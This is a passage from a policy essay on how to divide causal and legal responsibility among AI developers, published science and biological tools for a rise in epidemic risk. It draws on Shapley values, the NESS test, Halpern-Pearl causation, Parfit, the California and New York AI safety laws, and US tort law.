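### What each rule is good for

Crediting the last model to arrive identifies the release at which risk changed, which a government needs to know if it wants to tighten screening that month. It is a poor guide to blame, because the result depends on which model was released first. For the person with two weak stages, the chance of finishing rises from 0.007% to 0.36% with the first model and to 18% with the second, so the second model adds 98% of the total rise. If the two companies had swapped release dates, the other model would have added 98%. The Shapley value gives each model half, whichever came first.

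The but-for test suits a single contributor deciding what to do while everyone else's choices stay fixed. A company that wants to know what withholding its model would achieve should use this test.

The Shapley value is well suited to dividing a bill because its shares always add up to the whole and nobody can lower their share by arriving earlier. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's AI safety law, the largest developers already pay proportionate shares of the running costs of the office that supervises them. Splitting the cost of a fund for vaccines or disease surveillance would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

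But the Shapley value depends on how one counts the contributors. If "published science" is counted as a thousand indispensable papers, there are 1,002 contributors, and the new model's share falls from a third to about a tenth of one per cent. A share of the rise is also different from a share of the blame. In the case where either model is enough, science gets two thirds of the rise, but hardly anyone would assign that much of the blame to researchers who published their results decades ago to help treat disease.

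### Parfit's objection to shares

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing an outcome into shares leads people to make bad choices. In one of his examples, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. If you count your share of the rescue, joining saves 25 lives and leaving saves ten, so you should join, even though all 110 people would live if you left.

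In a second example, nobody can replace you, and you could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the miners saved is still 25, so if you decide by counting shares, you now leave to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die.

Both mistakes could occur with AI safeguards. Suppose a safeguard would remove the new model's help entirely but would cause 10,000 deaths a year by slowing medical research. If the rise requires all three contributors, the safeguard would prevent all 21,000 deaths, but it would not seem worthwhile when compared with the company's Shapley share of about 7,100. If either model is enough, even a safeguard that causes only 1,000 deaths would seem worthwhile when compared with the company's share of 3,500, though it would prevent none because the other model is still available.

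So a company shouldn't use its share to decide whether to release a model. Parfit also argued against judging an act only by its own effect. He imagined two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed. Neither shot made a difference, given the other, but Parfit held that both people acted wrongly because their acts together did the harm. Two developers are in a similar position if either one's model would have been enough for the harm, and neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

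### Causes that have a backup

Lawyers and computer scientists have developed accounts of causation for cases where the but-for test gives this odd result. The legal scholar Richard Wright set out the best-known legal account in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his *NESS test*, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Science and the new model together are sufficient for the rise, but science alone is not, so the new model is a cause. By the same reasoning, the earlier model is a cause too.

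Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, reached a similar result in 2005 with equations. Let S, A and B stand for science and the two models, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. When either model is enough, the outcome is

R = S × (1 − (1 − A) × (1 − B))

With everything present, changing A from 1 to 0 leaves R at 1. Halpern and Pearl allow the analyst to set B to 0 first. R then depends on A, so A is a cause. They restrict which changes the analyst may make, so that a backup that never took effect doesn't count as a cause. For example, if two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it, only the child who threw that stone broke the bottle, even though the second stone would have broken it a moment later.

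This matters because AI companies are likely to argue in their defence that the attacker could have used someone else's model. If an attacker relied on one model when an equally good one was available, the model they used still helped cause the attack. The other model's availability shows only that withholding the first might not have prevented the attack.

Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) added degrees of responsibility. A contributor's degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that contributor. When the rise requires science and both models, k is zero and each has a degree of 1. When science and either model are enough, science still has a degree of 1, but each model has a degree of ½. They treated blame separately because it also depends on what a person had reason to believe at the time.

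These accounts were designed for events that have happened. But a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic is a difference between two possible worlds, so measuring it still requires a baseline.

### Is the cause AI or biotechnology?

The same problem arises in a dispute about where the danger comes from. Some people see AI as the new threat, while others think biotechnology in general is driving the risk and AI is one of several advances making biological work easier.

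One argument for attributing the rise in risk to biotechnology is that a chatbot would have nothing to explain without decades of published methods. In the Active Site trial, beginners with only the internet did about as well on the core tasks as beginners who also had AI. The argument for attributing the rise to AI is that attacks stayed rare for years while the science was public, so something else must explain the recent change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) adds that AI could lower barriers without advancing biology, by reducing the expertise people need to use what already exists.

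The reply from the AI side attributes the rise in risk to whichever contribution arrived last. The timing is reasonable evidence about why risk might be rising now, but the older contributions are still just as necessary. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, is a similar case. It damages the brain only if a child has both the faulty genes and an ordinary diet. Changing either would prevent most of the damage, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage is genetic.

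The two categories also overlap. Specialised biological tools, such as models that design proteins, are themselves AI. Laboratory automation is older than chatbots, but AI agents can increasingly direct it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that general models and biological tools may create greater risks together than either does alone.

Suppose, for example, that a biological tool alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.1 percentage points, a general model alone would also raise it by 0.1, and the two together would raise it by 0.85. Whichever arrives second appears to add 0.75 points, or 88% of the total. The Shapley value, which averages each one's contribution over both orders of arrival, assigns 0.425 points to each. Someone who evaluated the two separately and added the results would predict a rise of 0.2 points and miss the other 0.65.

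The Forum concludes that no single entity can manage these risks. Its members are AI companies, which have an interest in sharing the responsibility, though the brief also assigns them tasks, such as testing how their agents behave when connected to biological tools. That conclusion doesn't follow just because several systems together cause the harm. If an attack required a general model, a biological tool and an automated laboratory, reliably controlling any one of them would stop it. Broad coordination becomes necessary when attackers can switch to another tool or model if one is blocked.

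Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, since they have tended to match the leading closed models within months. They also complicate the idea that a threshold is crossed only once. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from a model's capabilities by an exposure factor. They set this factor at 1 for ordinary public access, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy and modify them.

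Suppose a closed model reaches a capability threshold first, but its safeguards hold its exposure factor at 0.1, so it adds only 0.085 of the possible 0.85 points. Six months later, another developer releases an equally capable open model with an exposure factor of 1. That model adds the remaining 0.765 points. The open model caused nine tenths of the rise, so assigning responsibility to whoever crossed the threshold first would blame the more careful company.

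### Must a tool change the whole chain?

The protein-design model ESM3 has prompted a narrower version of the dispute. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues hold that a biological tool contributes meaningfully to real-world risk only if it changes the chain on its own. Qureshi and colleagues disagree because gains at several steps compound.

Unilateral change is far too strict a standard for being a cause. In the three-contributor case, the science and both models would fail it, so the rise would have no cause. Under the NESS test, a contributor need only be a necessary part of a set that is sufficient for the outcome.

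The sceptical view is stronger as a warning about the size of the risk, because help at some stages adds little while other stages remain very hard. How much ESM3 matters therefore depends on what else an attacker has. Qureshi and colleagues expect it to help mainly people with enough biological expertise, and suggest that language models could provide some of that expertise to others. This supports assessing ESM3 and language models together more than it supports treating ESM3 as a large risk by itself.

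The dispute matters in practice because regulators have to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but ESM3 generates proteins. Its training also used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3, even though one of the Act's annexes lists biological sequences as something to consider when designating a model.

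A law that covers only general models in effect makes the chatbot's developer responsible for the whole joint risk from the chatbot and biological tools. That may be defensible if the developer can control how they are combined, but an open biological tool could be just as necessary to an attack, and its developer would have no duties under that law.

### Should the developer of the crossing model answer for it?

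The argument for holding that developer responsible is that it could have foreseen the misuse and limited it. It tests the model before release, often for this kind of misuse. A scientist who published a method thirty years ago had no such warning. The developer of a closed model can also filter requests, vet users, delay the release or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall published science. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, which here will often be the company with the newest model.

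But which model supplies the last step can be a matter of chance. Two companies might take equal care over equally useful models and release them a week apart. If the second bore all the responsibility, the first would escape it only because of scheduling. The rule would also give companies bad incentives. A developer that removed one of two remaining barriers would bear no responsibility, and neither would anyone who released a model after a rival had crossed the threshold. The safest commercial strategy would therefore be to let someone else cross first and then release a similar model.

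It would also be hard to apply a rule that holds the model supplying the last step responsible for the whole rise. Companies have given dates for their own decisions about safeguards, but nobody has shown which model, if any, crossed a capability threshold.

Foreseeability and control are good reasons to hold a developer responsible, but they apply to any developer with evidence that its model helps at a stage where people still fail, whether or not that model came last. The developer of the last model usually has more of that evidence, because fewer barriers remain, and so has a stronger duty to act before release. The earlier developer in the example with two weak stages added only about 0.35 points, but it made the next improvement fifty times as dangerous. If its own tests showed this, it had a duty to keep its safeguards in place and to warn others. It would be reasonable to expect more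 of the last developer before release without holding it responsible for the whole rise.

### What California and New York count as a contribution

Two American states have put a standard of contribution into law. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that by mid-November the state had opened registration for developers and its attorney general had announced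 a unit to enforce the Act.

Both laws centre on "catastrophic risk". The text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to a sufficiently serious incident. These include incidents in which the model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a biological weapon. New York first used a different test, found in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

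| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the harm | "Materially contribute" | "Caused or materially enabled" | "Materially contribute" |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Or damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Harm inflicted by another person | No special test | Developer must be a substantial factor, and the act foreseeable and preventable | No special test, but the developer may argue that someone else is responsible |
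| Information available elsewhere | Excluded, unless the source is a foundation model | No exclusion | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Neither law's definitions cover "materially contribute". On an ordinary reading, a model can contribute materially without being the only cause, and perhaps without being a but-for cause. The new model would then probably count in both worked cases, much as it does under the NESS test. A court could read the phrase more narrowly. New York's original wording was closer to a test for liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that wording as narrower than California's, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

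The exclusion for public information implies a baseline. A developer need not count information that people can already get in a "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). The baseline therefore includes textbooks, papers and websites, but a developer can't exclude a risk just because a rival chatbot or an open-weight model gives the same answers.

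This baseline is pre-AI in one respect, since it leaves out other companies' models, but it has no fixed date. It moves as new papers and videos appear, unlike OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021. It also leaves some hard cases:

- If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, the website might count as a public source even though a foundation model wrote the answer.
- A narrow biological tool may not be general enough to be a foundation model, in which case its public output could belong in the baseline when a chatbot's does not.
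- The exclusion covers information. A model that coaches someone through a project for weeks may provide help that is not available elsewhere in a similar form, even if every individual fact is.

The third case matters most for the argument that risk could jump, because that argument depends on end-to-end guidance. A company that checked only whether each answer was on the internet could miss that guidance, which is the main thing its model adds.

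Both laws also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. This implies that such harm counts if the model did materially contribute, so a developer can't dismiss a risk merely because an attacker would also need a biological tool.

The developer of that tool would probably have no duties of its own, because both laws cover only foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly a hundred times what ESM3 used. The original RAISE Act also covered some smaller models that a developer had trained on the output of a larger one, but the amended Act does not. In policy proposals published in June, Anthropic (2026) adopts California's "materially contribute" wording but recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, and notes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

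These are mainly disclosure laws, which require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. The original RAISE Act would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. The phrase "materially contribute" therefore helps determine what a company must assess and report, but not who pays after an attack.

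The state laws may not last in their current form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft federal bill from June that would override state AI laws for three years. In July, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for catastrophic-risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

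### When the attacker is a criminal

Victims who want compensation would have to rely mostly on tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because the RAISE Act doesn't itself give them a right to sue. It does leave their rights under other laws intact. In a negligence case, they would generally need to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure was a factual cause of their injury, and that the connection was close enough to make the developer liable.

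The but-for test is the usual test of factual cause, but American courts make an exception when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The classic cases involve two fires that merge and burn down a house. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, each fire counts as a cause. If an attacker had used two models, either of which would have been enough alone, the models' developers would have trouble escaping liability by blaming each other.

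Statistics would be a weak substitute for evidence about what the attacker used. In cases about toxic substances, some American courts have looked for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk, because the exposure then more likely than not caused a particular illness. If AI raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, there would be an 85% chance that any given epidemic would not have happened without AI. But if ten models had each raised the risk by 20%, the figure for each model would be only 17%. On that evidence alone, AI as a whole would meet the courts' standard for causation, but no individual developer's model would. Records of the attacker's conversations could show which models helped, but a model running on a private computer might leave none.

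Courts in California and New York have a partial answer for cases where nobody can identify the source. The states' highest courts (California's in 1980 and New York's in 1989) let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken recover damages from its manufacturers according to each company's market share. Courts have rarely extended the idea, and it fits AI badly because models differ in ability and safeguards, while the drug was essentially the same whoever made it.

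The attacker's crime is the larger obstacle. Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation between an earlier careless act and the harm. The modern rule depends more on whether the crime was foreseeable. If the conduct was careless because it risked a crime, the crime doesn't automatically excuse it. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on the doorstep can't easily escape liability if a burglar uses them.

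Lawsuits over the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York had different results on whether anyone besides the bombers was legally responsible. In 1999, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against companies that had made ordinary products which the bombers turned into an explosive, finding that the companies had no duty to prevent that misuse and that their products were not the legal cause of the damage. But in 2005, a jury found the Port Authority, which owned the building, 68% responsible and the terrorists 32%. The agency's security planners had warned years earlier about a car bomb in the garage. New York's highest court overturned the result in 2011 because the Port Authority was entitled to governmental immunity, a defence that a private AI company would not normally have.

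Under New York's rules, a defendant found more than half responsible could have to pay all the damages, so the Port Authority might have owed more than the 68% the jury assigned to it. The jury was also measuring fault, which neither the but-for test nor the Shapley value measures. It gave more weight to a warning the agency had ignored than to the agency's physical contribution to the explosion.

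A company that runs a closed model looks more like the garage owner than the manufacturers. It serves each request itself, can refuse it, and has often warned in writing about this kind of misuse. Its safety framework could therefore help victims show that an attack was foreseeable, but it could also help the company show that it took reasonable care. The developer of an open-weight model looks more like a manufacturer after release, since it no longer controls what people do with the model. For that reason, a court might hold it to a higher standard when it releases the model. No court has yet decided a case about an AI-assisted biological attack, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

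Complying with regulation would probably not settle the matter either. California's SB 813 lets developers volunteer for an audit, which is relevant to liability but not conclusive (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Anthropic similarly argues in its June proposals that complying with a federal safety law should not protect a developer from claims under state law.

California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The attorney general's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Because the case concerns OpenAI's own conduct, it may show what courts expect of a careful developer but is less likely to show how they would treat a criminal user.

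Some legislators want to change the liability rules. A federal product liability bill, whose text is on congress.wiki, would cover products that are unreasonably dangerous when someone misuses them in a reasonably foreseeable way, which could include a deliberate attack. The Rhode Island legislature's *H 8052* (2026) would make developers liable for certain injuries however careful they had been, but only if the user neither intended the harmful conduct nor caused it through negligence. It would therefore exclude most deliberate attacks.

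Even a rule that favoured victims could not compensate them for an epidemic on the scale Righetti considers. At only $1 million per death, damages for 2.5 million deaths would come to $2.5 trillion, which is more than almost any company is worth. A developer can't lose more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to guard against the worst outcomes.
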